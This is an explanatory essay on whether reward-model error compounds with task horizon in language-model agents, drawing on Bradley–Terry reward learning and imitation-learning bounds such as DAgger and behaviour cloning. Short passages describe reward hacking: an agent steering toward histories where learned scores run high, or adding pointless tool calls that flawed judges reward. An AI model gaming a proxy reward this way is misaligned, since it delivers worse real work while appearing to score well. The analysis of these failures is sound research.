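# Does error in a learned reward compound with horizon in language-model agents?

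## What would it mean for a reward error to compound?

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model works on a task through a series of actions. The model writes a message or a command, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. Developers often train such agents with a reward model, a second model that scores behaviour in place of the people or tests that would judge it properly. Reward models make mistakes, and training on mistaken scores can spoil a single answer if the agent answers one question and stops, but in a task with fifty actions it can spoil an early action on which all the later ones build. The question is how fast this damage grows as tasks get longer.

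### Turns, histories and a repository to repair

A turn is one cycle of output and reply. A task's horizon, written H, is the number of turns in it. A trajectory is the ordered record of every output and reply in one attempt. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action after a given history. Here the policy is the language model itself.

The word "history" matters in that definition because a coding agent, unlike a chess program, which can choose its move from the board alone, cannot see the whole state of the computer it works on. It sees only what its commands have returned so far. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, therefore define the policy over the sequence of all previous observations, actions and rewards. *AgentRL* (2025) similarly defines the state as the condition of the environment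 together with the text of the trajectory so far. So an early mistake stays in the input to every later decision. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives examples of mistakes that later steps reuse as if they were correct, such as a wrong column in a table or a plan built on a misdiagnosis.

Suppose a library for handling dates loses the time zone whenever a program reads a date and prints it again. A user reports the bug, and an agent has to fix it in the project's repository (its full collection of source files). The repair counts as successful if it passes a test suite that the agent has never seen. *HE-SNR* (2026) describes this format for SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports. The agent first looks for the faulty code, then reproduces the bug, edits the source and runs tests. Suppose this takes 50 turns, and the crucial decision comes at turn 12, when the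 agent must decide whether the fault lies in the function that reads dates or the one that prints them. The fault is in the reading function.

Fifty turns is a realistic length. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) ran four models on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench. In the main settings, Mistral-Medium-3.5's median attempt took 50 to 53 turns, and the medians for all four models ranged from 32 to 74. Some tasks are much longer. In one session reported in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the agent took more than 1,000 steps.

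These figures also show that H depends on the agent as well as the task. The models in Fan and colleagues' study needed very different numbers of turns for the same bugs, and one model's median rose from 74 to 108 turns when the researchers took away its planning tool. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), by contrast, defines horizon as a property of the task and not of the system attempting it. The history can also be incomplete, because when it grows too long, the software around the model may cut old tool outputs or replace the oldest turns with a summary.

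### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, so developers collect comparisons instead. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set out a method in which a person looks at two short stretches of an agent's behaviour and says which is better. For language models the usual comparison is between two replies to the same prompt, and the usual statistical model is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each reply a score r and makes the probability of preferring reply A to reply B depend on the difference:

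P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

At turn 12 of the repair, reply A opens the function that reads dates, and reply B starts rewriting the function that prints them. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives a predicted probability of about 0.82 that a rater prefers A. The training penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.20 if the rater chose A and about 1.70 if the rater chose B. "Learning a reward" here means only adjusting the model to lower the average penalty over many thousands of comparisons.

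Only the difference between the two scores matters, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 0.82. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the zero level of a reward model is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. This is harmless when the model ranks two replies to one prompt, but it can be a problem when someone adds up scores over 50 turns, because each turn has a different history and so possibly a different zero. An agent could then raise its total by steering towards histories where the scores happen to be high, and no comparison between two replies to the same history would reveal this.

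Once the reward model is trained, the language model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard objective as the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the policy that training started from. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far apart their probability distributions are. The penalty is needed because the score is only a proxy, and too much optimization against a proxy produces a policy that scores well because of the proxy's flaws.

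In its standard form, this procedure has a horizon of one. The model replies once to a prompt from a dataset, and the episode ends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the training of agents, where the horizon exceeds one and the reward may come for completing the task, for progress along the way, or both. The comparison data is also limited. According to *MUSIC* (2025), common preference datasets contain mostly single-turn pairs, or longer conversations that differ only in their last turn. Training on such data produces a single-turn reward model, which scores one response to a given history without seeing what follows.

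### Wrong action, wrong score, wrong target

Suppose the agent has used all 50 of its turns and the hidden tests fail. The failure could have three quite different explanations, which people tend to conflate when they talk about "compounding error" in agents.

The policy may have taken the wrong action even though the reward was correct. In that case, the reward model would have correctly ranked the reading function first at turn 12, but the agent went to the printing function anyway, perhaps because it had never encountered a similar history in training. The classical theory of compounding error is about this kind of failure and comes from imitation learning, which trains a learner to copy an expert.

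Or the reward model may have been wrong by the standard it was meant to learn, scoring the worse reply above the better one. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge agents' trajectories, reports that when a task needed no tools, the judges often marked down efficient, direct answers and rewarded needless tool calls. A repair agent trained on such scores could learn to add pointless searches to its work because its training rewarded them.

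The remaining possibility is that the score measured the wrong thing. A tidy, well-explained edit to the printing function may deserve a high mark as an edit, even though it hides the real bug. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that asks for more details when it could have answered at once. Whether the question was a good move depends on what the user says next and what the chatbot does with it, so a rater who sees only that turn can hardly judge. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) reports that, in simulated conversations, replies that were acceptable one at a time did harm over five turns. Scoring each step does not fix this by itself. Lambert notes that the labels used for step-by-step reward models record whether a step is correct, and a step can be correct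 without the model being on the right path.

More and better ratings can fix a wrong score but not a wrong target, because even a perfectly accurate measure of turn quality doesn't measure how well the whole conversation goes. To fix the target, a developer has to change what gets scored. *CollabLLM* (2025) does this by simulating how a conversation might continue after each response and rewarding the response based on the simulated outcomes.

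An agent can also finish more tasks without making better individual moves, if it gets better at recovering when something goes wrong. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning over many turns did not consistently improve agents' single actions. The advantage of this training was more apparent in states where something had already gone wrong, and late in long trajectories.

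### Accumulating and compounding

Error accumulates when it grows in proportion to the number of turns, and compounds when it grows faster than that. If flaws in the reward reduce the agent's true reward by 0.02 units at every turn, the loss accumulates to 1 unit over 50 turns and 2 units over 100. If instead each flaw makes later turns a little worse, so that the agent loses 0.001 units at turn 1, 0.002 at turn 2, and so on, the loss compounds. It reaches about 1.3 units over 50 turns and about 5 over 100, nearly quadrupling when the number of turns doubles.

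Error can grow even faster when a learned model predicts the next state of the world and then takes its own prediction as the next input. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if each prediction is off by at most ε, the error after H steps can grow roughly like ε·L^H/(L − 1), where L is the factor by which one step can stretch a small difference. For L = 1.1, L^H is about 117 at 50 steps and nearly 14,000 at 100.

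The literature does not use "accumulate" and "compound" consistently. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* puts "error accumulation" in a heading and then describes errors that compound. Chen and colleagues use "compound" for the textbook model in which every step carries the same independent chance of a fatal mistake, so the probability of success falls exponentially. With a 2% chance of a fatal mistake per turn, an agent gets through 50 turns about 36% of the time and 100 turns about 13% of the time. Doubling the number of turns therefore raises the probability of failure from 64% to 87%, which is less than double. By the definition used here, such errors accumulate but do not compound, and the probability of failure levels off as it approaches 100%. Chen and colleagues call the model a useful null model, not a confirmed law, and whether real agents do worse than it predicts has to be measured.

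### How much reward is at stake

The answer also depends on how the total reward is scaled. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lets the total reward for a trajectory lie between 0 and R. For an agent that copies an expert over a horizon of H turns and errs at some average rate per turn, a standard analysis limits the loss to about R × H × the error rate. If R stays at 1, doubling the horizon doubles this limit. If each turn is worth up to 1, then R equals H and doubling the horizon quadruples the limit, which is the well-known quadratic bound for imitation learning. The agent makes the same mistakes in both cases, but in the second the total reward it can lose grows with the horizon.

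The right convention depends on the task. The date library either works at the end or it does not, so a repair that took 100 turns is worth no more than one that took 50. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) scores its tasks this way, with one reward between 0 and 1 after the last turn. By contrast, an agent that answers a stream of customers does more good or more harm the longer it runs.

Theorists cap the total reward to test whether long tasks are harder for reasons other than having more at stake. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that they are, with difficulty growing at least in proportion to the horizon, H. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) showed that, with the total capped at 1, no lower bound on the experience an agent needs to learn can grow polynomially with H. This result does not cover the effect of a wrong reward.

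As *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) explains, dividing rewards of up to 1 per turn by H fits them under the cap. A loss that grew in proportion to H then becomes constant. But the capped setting is more general, because the whole reward may come from one turn. In the repair, the agent can lose the full point at turn 12, not just a fiftieth of it.

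Comparing learned and true rewards can be misleading because Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit. The sum of 50 scores can be large, while the reward from the hidden tests is never more than 1. The difference between the two totals would grow with the horizon even if the reward model ranked every reply perfectly.

### What would count as an answer

The notation here follows Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* The true reward is r* and the learned reward is r̂. J(π) is the true total reward that policy π earns on average, and J_r̂(π) is the total that the learned reward assigns to it. The gap between the two measures how badly the learned reward misjudges the policy. An agent's users lose a different quantity, the true reward given up by training on r̂ instead of r*. This loss is J(π*) − J(π̂), where π* is the policy that results from training on r* and π̂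 is the policy that results from training on r̂.

The question is then how J(π*) − J(π̂) changes as H grows, with the reward model's average error per turn held fixed on histories like those in its training data.

A clean test would take tasks of one kind at, say, 25, 50 and 100 turns, and train two agents at each length, one on the true reward and one on the learned reward. The loss is how much less true reward the second agent earns. When every turn has its own reward, reward error accumulates if the loss doubles as the number of turns doubles, and compounds if the loss more than doubles. The loss could also grow more slowly than the number of turns, because errors cancel or the agent repairs their effects.

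With a pass-or-fail reward, the loss cannot exceed 1, so its total size is a poor guide to compounding on long tasks. A better measure is how much training on the learned reward raises the chance of a fatal mistake at each turn, given that none has happened yet. The error accumulates if this increase stays constant and compounds if it grows from turn to turn. A reward model that is less accurate on the histories the trained agent reaches than on those in its own training data would also suggest compounding, because a small error could then lead to larger ones.

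A falling success rate on longer tasks is not enough to show that reward error compounds. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that agents resolve fewer issues as the number of turns rises, but harder bugs take more turns, so the same decline could appear under a flawless reward. The test therefore needs the agent trained on the true reward, because its failures show how much of the decline comes from the policy and the difficulty of the tasks. A third agent, trained on accurate human ratings of every turn, would separate the other two causes, the reward model's inaccuracy and the wrong target. Any remaining gap between this agent and the one trained on the true reward would come from the wrong target, and a more accurate reward model would not close it.

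## When do imitation errors grow with the square of the horizon?

The classical theory of compounding error comes from imitation learning, in which a learner trains on records of an expert performing a task many times. In the method called behaviour cloning, the learner uses ordinary supervised learning to predict what the expert did in each state the expert reached. A "state" is whatever the policy bases its choice on, which for a language-model agent is the history.

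Supervised learning normally assumes that test inputs resemble training inputs. A cloned policy breaks this assumption because its actions change what it sees next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss can then grow with the square of the horizon. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a simple form of the result. If each turn is worth up to 1 and the learner errs at rate ε on the expert's states, it loses at most εH² compared with the expert over H turns.

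### From an error rate to a lost task

The bound follows from three steps. Imagine the expert and the learner starting the same task with the same luck. As long as the learner picks the expert's action every time, both are in the same state, so the error rate from training still applies. The chance that they have parted by turn t is therefore at most the sum of the error rates on turns 1 to t, and this sum cannot exceed Hε. Once they have parted, the training data gives no assurance about what the learner will do, and in the worst case it loses the full unit of reward on every remaining turn. Adding up the H turns gives

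loss ≤ Σ (chance of having parted by turn t) ≤ H × Hε = εH².

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal version of the argument in which the agent errs with probability ε at every turn and never recovers. In a task of H turns, the first mistake falls on turn t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and the agent loses that turn and all later ones, H−t+1 in total. With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is about 4.9 turns out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200. Doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss, so the error compounds. If the agent instead recovers after one turn, it loses only one turn per mistake, and the expected loss is 0.1 turns out of 100 and 0.2 out of 200.

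The full εH² would be 10 and 40 turns, about twice the loss in this example. An agent can lose that much if its mistakes all come at the start. For example, an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 turns could mean a 10% chance of a mistake on turn 1 and no chance of one afterwards. If that mistake loses all 100 turns, the expected loss is 10 turns. The loss cannot grow with the square of the horizon forever, because an agent can lose at most H turns. For the agent with ε = 0.001, going from 1,000 turns to 2,000 roughly triples the loss, from 368 to 1,136.

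Imitation errors can grow with the square of the horizon even when a mistake does not cause permanent failure. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. The model is trained with the correct previous item but in use sees its own last prediction. The expected number of wrong items is then H/2 − (1−(1−2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2. At ε = 0.001, this is 4.7 items out of 100 and 17.7 out of 200, close to the loss from permanent failure, although the share of wrong items approaches only half over very long sequences.

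Error grows with the square of the horizon here only because each turn has its own reward. If the task is instead scored pass or fail, the agent that never recovers from a mistake fails 9.5% of the time over 100 turns and 18.1% over 200, which is slightly less than double.

### What a mistake costs if the expert takes over

An agent could lose those 4.9 turns in two ways. It could make mistakes that nobody could repair, such as deleting the only copy of a repository. Or it could make mistakes that the expert would fix in one turn, but keep going wrong because it never saw the expert in that position. More training could teach the agent to recover from the second kind of mistake, but not the first.

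The performance difference lemma separates the two cases. Write π_E for the expert and π_L for the learner, with J again the average total reward. Let Q_E(x, a) be the reward still to come if the agent takes action a in state x and the expert makes every later choice. Then

J(π_E) − J(π_L) = Σ over turns h of the average of [ Q_E(x, expert's action) − Q_E(x, learner's action) ],

where the average runs over the states x that the learner itself reaches at turn h. The bracket is the advantage of the expert's action over the learner's, counting everything that follows.

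The proof uses a chain of mixed policies. In the first, the expert plays all H turns. In the second, the learner plays turn 1 and the expert plays the rest. In the third, the learner plays turns 1 and 2, and so on until the learner plays every turn. Neighbouring policies differ only in who plays one turn, so the difference in their rewards is the average reward lost when the learner plays that turn and the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Adding these differences gives the whole reward gap between expert and learner.

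Now let μ be the most that any single wrong action can cost under this arrangement. Foster and colleagues call it the recoverability parameter. Turns on which the learner agrees with the expert contribute nothing to the sum, so

loss ≤ μ × H × ε_L,

where ε_L is the learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself. Behaviour cloning controls ε, the error rate on the expert's states, and the two rates can be far apart.

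For the agent that deletes repositories, μ is the whole horizon, because a deletion on turn 1 loses every turn even if the expert takes over on turn 2, so the bound is again quadratic. For the agent that merely doesn't know the way back, μ is 1, and the 4.9 lost turns mean that ε_L is 0.049, which is 49 times the training error rate. At 200 turns, ε_L is 0.094. The learner's measured accuracy on expert data is unchanged, but it errs more often on longer tasks because it spends a larger share of its turns in states the expert never showed it. This mismatch between the states in training and the states the learner encounters in use is called covariate shift.

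### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for lowering ε_L. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the result.
2. The learner acts on its own. For every state it reaches, the expert says what it would have done there.
3. These answers join all the earlier data, the learner trains again on the whole set, and the process returns to step 2.

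After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation. In the repair of the date library, an agent might start rewriting the printing function at turn 12. The expert reads that history and answers that the next step is to undo the edit and open the function that reads dates. The agent still takes its own action, but its next version will have trained on the expert's correction. Optionally, the expert can control some turns in early rounds, when a poor learner would otherwise reach states that a better one never visits. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, with the expert in control only in the first round, often worked best.

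The guarantee is a loss of at most μHε_N plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH, where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states that the successive learners visited. This rate differs from ε and may be higher, because the policy has to copy the expert in awkward positions as well as good ones. The proof assumes a strongly convex training loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

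Whether DAgger helps depends on μ. Ross and colleagues note that if the expert can return within a few steps to roughly where it would have been anyway, μ stays constant as tasks lengthen, and the loss grows in proportion to H. In the worst case μ itself grows with H, and the guarantee is no better than that for behaviour cloning. They also point out that μ is never more than 1 if the cost is simply disagreement with the expert. Linear growth is therefore much easier to guarantee when the goal is to match the expert's actions than when it is to finish the task.

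### A worst case that questions cannot fix

The quadratic bound limits how much worse than the expert a learner with a given error rate can do. It doesn't show whether a better learner could avoid quadratic growth, and neither does Ross and Bagnell's example. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that behaviour cloning solves that example perfectly after seeing a single expert trajectory.

They therefore built a harder one. In every working state, only the expert's action keeps the task going, and any other action leads to a dead state with no reward for the rest of the task. After each correct action, the environment draws the next state independently. Most states are rare, with probability 1/(N+1) each, where N is the number of demonstrations. The expert may also act differently in the same state at different turns, so the learner needs a demonstration of each state at each turn. When N is large,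 the demonstrations for any one turn miss about 37% of the rare states, and the learner can only guess in those. Its error rate is therefore at least of order |S|/N, where |S| is the number of states. Because a wrong guess loses all remaining reward, the loss is of order |S|H²/N, up to a maximum of H.

The result holds even if the learner can ask the expert for the right action in every state it reaches. While the learner follows the answers, it stays on the path a demonstration would have shown, and once it does something else, it lands in the dead state and learns nothing more in that attempt. So N attempts with questions give the learner no more information than N demonstrations, and DAgger cannot beat behaviour cloning here. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because μ is the whole horizon in this example.

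Knowing how the environment responds to actions does help. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm, Mimic-MD, for a learner that knows the probability of every next state. It splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert wherever the first half shows what to do. Elsewhere it picks actions so that its pattern of visits matches the second half. For a deterministic expert, the loss is of order |S|H^(3/2)/N. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) proves that the power 3/2 is the best possible in this setting when there are at least three states, so the worst-case loss for a given number of demonstrations grows faster than linearly with the horizon even when the learner knows the environment completely.

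### Why a shared policy can escape the square

For over a decade, researchers usually took these results to mean that behaviour cloning's error grows with the square of the horizon, and that interaction with the expert can remove this quadratic growth. Foster and colleagues showed that this reading is too pessimistic about behaviour cloning, at least in the form developers use for language models.

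That form minimises the log loss, which at each turn is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. Probabilities of successive actions multiply, so their logarithms add, and minimising the total loss selects the policy that makes the expert's whole trajectories most probable. Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit the distance between the learner's distribution over trajectories and the expert's to order log|Π|/n, which doesn't include the horizon. Here n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses among.

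The remaining step is to turn this distance into lost reward. For a deterministic expert, the probability that learner and expert disagree at least once during a task is the same whichever of them is acting, since they see identical states until the first disagreement. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore adds nothing to the bound. If the total reward lies between 0 and R, the loss is at most R times the probability of a disagreement. With probability 1 − δ, the loss is therefore at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

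With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.014R. On a pass-or-fail task, the learner's success rate is therefore at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 100 turns or 1,000. If each turn is worth up to 1, the learner loses at most 1.4 out of a possible 100 over 100 turns and 2.8 out of 200 over 200 turns, so the maximum loss grows linearly with the number of turns and does not compound.

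This result is consistent with the classical bound because the two hold different things fixed. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per turn and let the horizon grow, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, so the error rate per turn can fall as the horizon grows. For example, a learner that makes exactly one mistake in each of 5% of trajectories has half the error rate per turn at 200 turns that it has at 100. The older argument combined two worst cases that cannot occur together in this setting. The average error per turn is as high as the theory allows only if the learner errs throughout the few trajectories it gets wrong, but the extra factor of H arises only if it makes a single early error in each of many trajectories. The test of reward error proposed in the previous section fixes the error per turn, so it is closer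 to Ross and Bagnell's setting.

The result also requires log|Π| to stay the same as tasks lengthen. This can hold if the policy uses the same parameters at every turn. If each turn has its own policy, the learner must learn H separate policies, and the bound depends on the horizon again. The table gives Foster and colleagues' bounds, leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors. Here c is log|Π|, and c₁ is the same quantity for the policy of a single turn.

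| Reward | Deterministic expert, shared parameters | Deterministic expert, separate policy for each turn | Stochastic expert, shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total between 0 and R | R·c/n | R·H·c₁/n | R·√(c/n) |
| Up to 1 per turn (R = H) | H·c/n | H²·c₁/n | H·√(c/n) |

Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case belongs in the H² cell because their expert may act differently at every turn. The two papers therefore agree.

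A stochastic expert, one that sometimes acts differently in the same situation, is harder to copy because two of its own runs can disagree, so counting disagreements no longer shows how well the learner has copied it. The loss now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the bound in the table still only doubles when H doubles. But to keep the loss below a fixed number of turns when H doubles, the developer needs four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert. Foster and colleagues prove that this quadratic growth in the data required is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can question the expert. The growth becomes linear if no single action changes the expected outcome by more than a constant amount in either direction. If the total reward is capped, the bound doesn't depend on the horizon,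 even for a stochastic expert.

### What is left for interaction to do

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the H·c/n bound for every class of policies, even if it can query the expert and μ is 1. With shared parameters, DAgger's bound is μH·c/n, which is smaller than R·c/n only if μ is less than R/H, the average reward available per turn. With a separate policy for each turn, DAgger has the better bound, μH·c₁/n against H²·c₁/n. Foster and colleagues stress that nearly all practical work shares parameters.

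The comparison changes if expert annotations are priced by the state instead of by the trajectory. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, object that Foster and colleagues count whole annotated trajectories, although a learner might need the expert's answer in only a few states. Li and Zhang's algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the trajectory, asks the expert what to do there, and updates immediately. Its loss is at most on the order of μH·c divided by the number of answers. If an answer costs C times as much as one state and action from a ready-made demonstration, Stagger has the better guarantee whenever C is well below R/μ. With 100 turns worth 1 each, and mistakes that each lose only one turn's reward, R/μ is 100, so Stagger can have the better guarantee even when an answer costs many times as much as a demonstrated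 step.

Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated robots with a horizon of 1,000. When answers and demonstrated steps counted equally as annotations, Stagger learned better and more steadily than behaviour cloning, and on several robots it needed only half as many annotations to match or beat cloning. The gains were small on the two easier robots, Ant and Hopper. The proof assumes a deterministic expert that the learner can represent exactly, so this advantage doesn't depend on a weak model.

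Interaction can also save the learner from having to copy a difficult move. Foster and colleagues give an example, which they call somewhat contrived, of a two-turn task where the expert's first move is very complicated and its second is simple. A learner with only demonstrations needs a great many of them to reproduce the first move. DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn to correct it on the second, which takes few attempts. Because the task has only two turns, this benefit has nothing to do with errors compounding over a long task.

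### Experiments with longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested their theory by training a network to copy an expert network of the same architecture, with rewards scaled so that the expert's average was at most 1. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 turns in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and Beamrider, an Atari game. The loss was largely independent of the horizon in both, though in Beamrider it fell as the game lengthened. They suggest this is because longer trajectories supply more training examples.

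These two tasks suit the theory well. Walking for 500 steps requires much the same skill as walking for 50, and the learner has the same architecture as the expert, so it can represent the expert. In a third task, a car had to steer between obstacles to reach a goal, and performance fell slightly as the horizon grew.

The language experiment is less clear. A small GPT-2-style transformer learned to complete strings of brackets by closing three kinds of bracket in the correct order, and scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Foster and colleagues describe the results in their introduction as largely independent of the horizon, but in their results section they report that, for a given number of demonstrations, the loss rose as the strings grew longer. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy, and so a larger c. As evidence, they show that a rough measure of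 complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, also rises with the horizon. It rises much less for the car, whose performance also fell less. This is plausible, but a correlation across two tasks is weak evidence. If the explanation is correct, the theory is less reassuring for the many tasks that are long because they are more complicated.

### When the model cannot copy the expert

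The discussion so far has assumed that the learner can match the expert exactly, given enough data. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that whether this assumption holds largely determines whether errors compound. They distinguish three regimes.

In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert's policy, so more data drives ε towards zero and plain behaviour cloning works. In the hard regime, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, so some error remains however much data it has, and its mistakes lead to states that the expert never visits. Without access to the expert, loss of order εH² is unavoidable in the worst case. The regime between these two is called the Goldilocks regime. The learner still cannot match the expert, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so the demonstrations contain some examples of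 recovery.

The bound in this middle regime depends on how often the learner reaches a state divided by how often the expert does. If this ratio is never more than C, the error rate on the learner's states is at most C times the error rate on the expert's. By the performance difference lemma, the loss is then at most μCHε, or εH² if that is smaller. With ε = 0.001, μ = 1 and C = 5, the loss is at most 0.5 turns out of 100 and 1 out of 200. But the growth is linear only if C stays fixed. The learner that didn't know the way back erred 49 times as often on its own states as on the expert's over 100 turns and 94 times as often over 200, so its C would have to be at least 49 and 94 respectively.

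Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods, called ALICE, for the Goldilocks regime. One version runs the learner in a simulator to see which states it reaches, then gives more weight to demonstrations from those states. If the estimated weights are accurate, the loss is of order μHε without querying the expert again.

Their main example of how such errors start is a self-driving car. An expert who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a learner that sees the previous action can predict the expert very well by repeating it. When the learner drives, braking once by mistake then makes it brake again. Language-model agents also see their earlier actions in the history, and could learn the same habit if their demonstrations rarely switch approaches.

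Spencer and colleagues report that behaviour cloning with 25 expert trajectories scored 500 out of 500 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and 5,349 on Walker2d, where the expert scored 5,496. They conclude that the standard benchmarks fall in the easy regime and cannot reveal the compounding that engineers see in practice. Foster and colleagues' later result on Walker2d fits this view.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies next-token prediction when the model cannot match the expert exactly. It compares the model that training selects with the best one available, measuring each by its distance from the expert's distribution over whole sequences. Under log loss, the selected model's squared distance can exceed the best model's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to H. If the best model's squared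 distance is 0.001 and H is 100, training could select a model with a squared distance of about 0.1, ignoring constants. In the worst case the factor is infinite, because log loss grows without bound as the probability a model gives to something the expert did approaches zero. A few rare events can therefore lead training to select a bad model over a good one.

Rohatgi and colleagues can lower the factor to roughly H by modifying the loss. They prove that no objective that adds up a separate loss for each step can lower it further, including the objectives of interactive methods such as DAgger. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the growth altogether, but the known method for using it is impractical to compute. Rohatgi and colleagues also show, for a simplified class of language models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can remove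 most of the dependence on H. In their main example, H counts tokens rather than turns, so a 50-turn repair with 200 tokens of output per turn would have a horizon of 10,000.

The effect of misfit on imitation error depends heavily on how misfit is measured. Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning keeps its horizon-free guarantee if the best available policy is close to the expert under a stricter measure of distance between whole trajectories, which can be infinite where Rohatgi and colleagues' measure is small. A model with a small, constant misfit at every turn may not meet this condition, because the misfits can add up over the trajectory and bring back the factor of H.

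### Which of these assumptions fit a language-model agent

Two of the favourable assumptions clearly hold for language-model agents that learn from demonstrations. The same weights choose the action at turn 1 and at turn 50, and supervised training uses log loss. The table's only H² bound is in the column that assumes a separate policy for each turn, so that column is the least relevant to these agents. For a bug fix, the total reward is also capped, which removes the other common source of growth.

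A deterministic expert is less realistic. Two engineers looking for the same bug may open different files first, and a stronger language model used as the teacher usually samples its outputs at random. When the expert isn't deterministic and the task gives a reward on every turn, the amount of data needed should grow faster than the horizon.

The most doubtful assumption is that the model can represent the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues say language models may fall short because a model of limited capacity has to fit a very complex distribution, and because developers often train a weaker model to copy a stronger one. The model may also lack information the expert had. For example, an engineer who remembers how the date library came to be written may go straight to the right function, though nothing in the history explains why. A model trained on that demonstration can learn to go straight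 to a function, but not how to choose the right one.

Coverage is also poor, almost by construction, because an agent's history keeps a mistake even after the agent has corrected it. A robot that stumbles, by contrast, can recover to the same state as if it had never stumbled. If the demonstrations contain only repairs made without mistakes, the expert never produced a history with a corrected mistake, and Spencer and colleagues' ratio is strictly infinite. In practice, a language model may treat such a history much like one without the mistake, so the ratio may overstate the danger, and by how much is an empirical question.

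Recoverability depends on when a mistake happens, which the single number μ does not capture. Suppose the expert would complete the repair 95% of the time. If the agent edits the wrong function at turn 12 and the expert takes over at turn 13, there are 38 turns left to undo the damage, and the chance of success may fall only to 93%. The same edit at turn 49 leaves one turn and could lower the chance of success to nearly zero. Since μ is the largest drop in the chance of success from any mistake at any turn, it would be about 0.95 here, and the bound μHε_L would greatly exaggerate the harm from typical mistakes. The performance difference lemma uses the average drop from the mistakes the agent actually makes, which is a better guide for tasks of this kind. That average is still large when the typical mistake is irreversible, such as sending a customer the wrong email or deleting a database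 that had no backup, because an expert who takes over on the next turn can do little about it.

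## How does an error in the reward spread over a whole trajectory?

Mistakes in a cloned policy can compound because a wrong action changes every state that follows, but a wrong score doesn't change the environment. If a reward model scores an edit to the printing function 0.1 too high, the files, the tests and the user's reply are the same as under a correct score. The error does harm only through training, by making the agent more likely to choose whatever the reward model overrates. The amount of harm depends on how the agent uses the scores and on whose histories the developer used to check them.

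### The basic decomposition

In the most favourable case, the agent maximises the total learned reward over the whole trajectory. Adding and subtracting learned totals splits its loss into three brackets:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J_r̂(π*)] + [J_r̂(π*) − J_r̂(π̂)] + [J_r̂(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest learned total of any policy. That leaves the amount by which the learned reward underrates the best policy, plus the amount by which it overrates the trained one. Each of these is a sum over H turns. Writing ε(π) for the average size of the scoring error per turn on the histories that policy π reaches,

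loss ≤ H × [ε(π*) + ε(π̂)].

Jia and colleagues use this argument for rewards learned from preferences. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general theorem for world models, which predict both the reward and the next state. The bound above is the special case in which the predicted next states are exact. If training stops short of the highest possible total learned reward, the bound grows by the shortfall.

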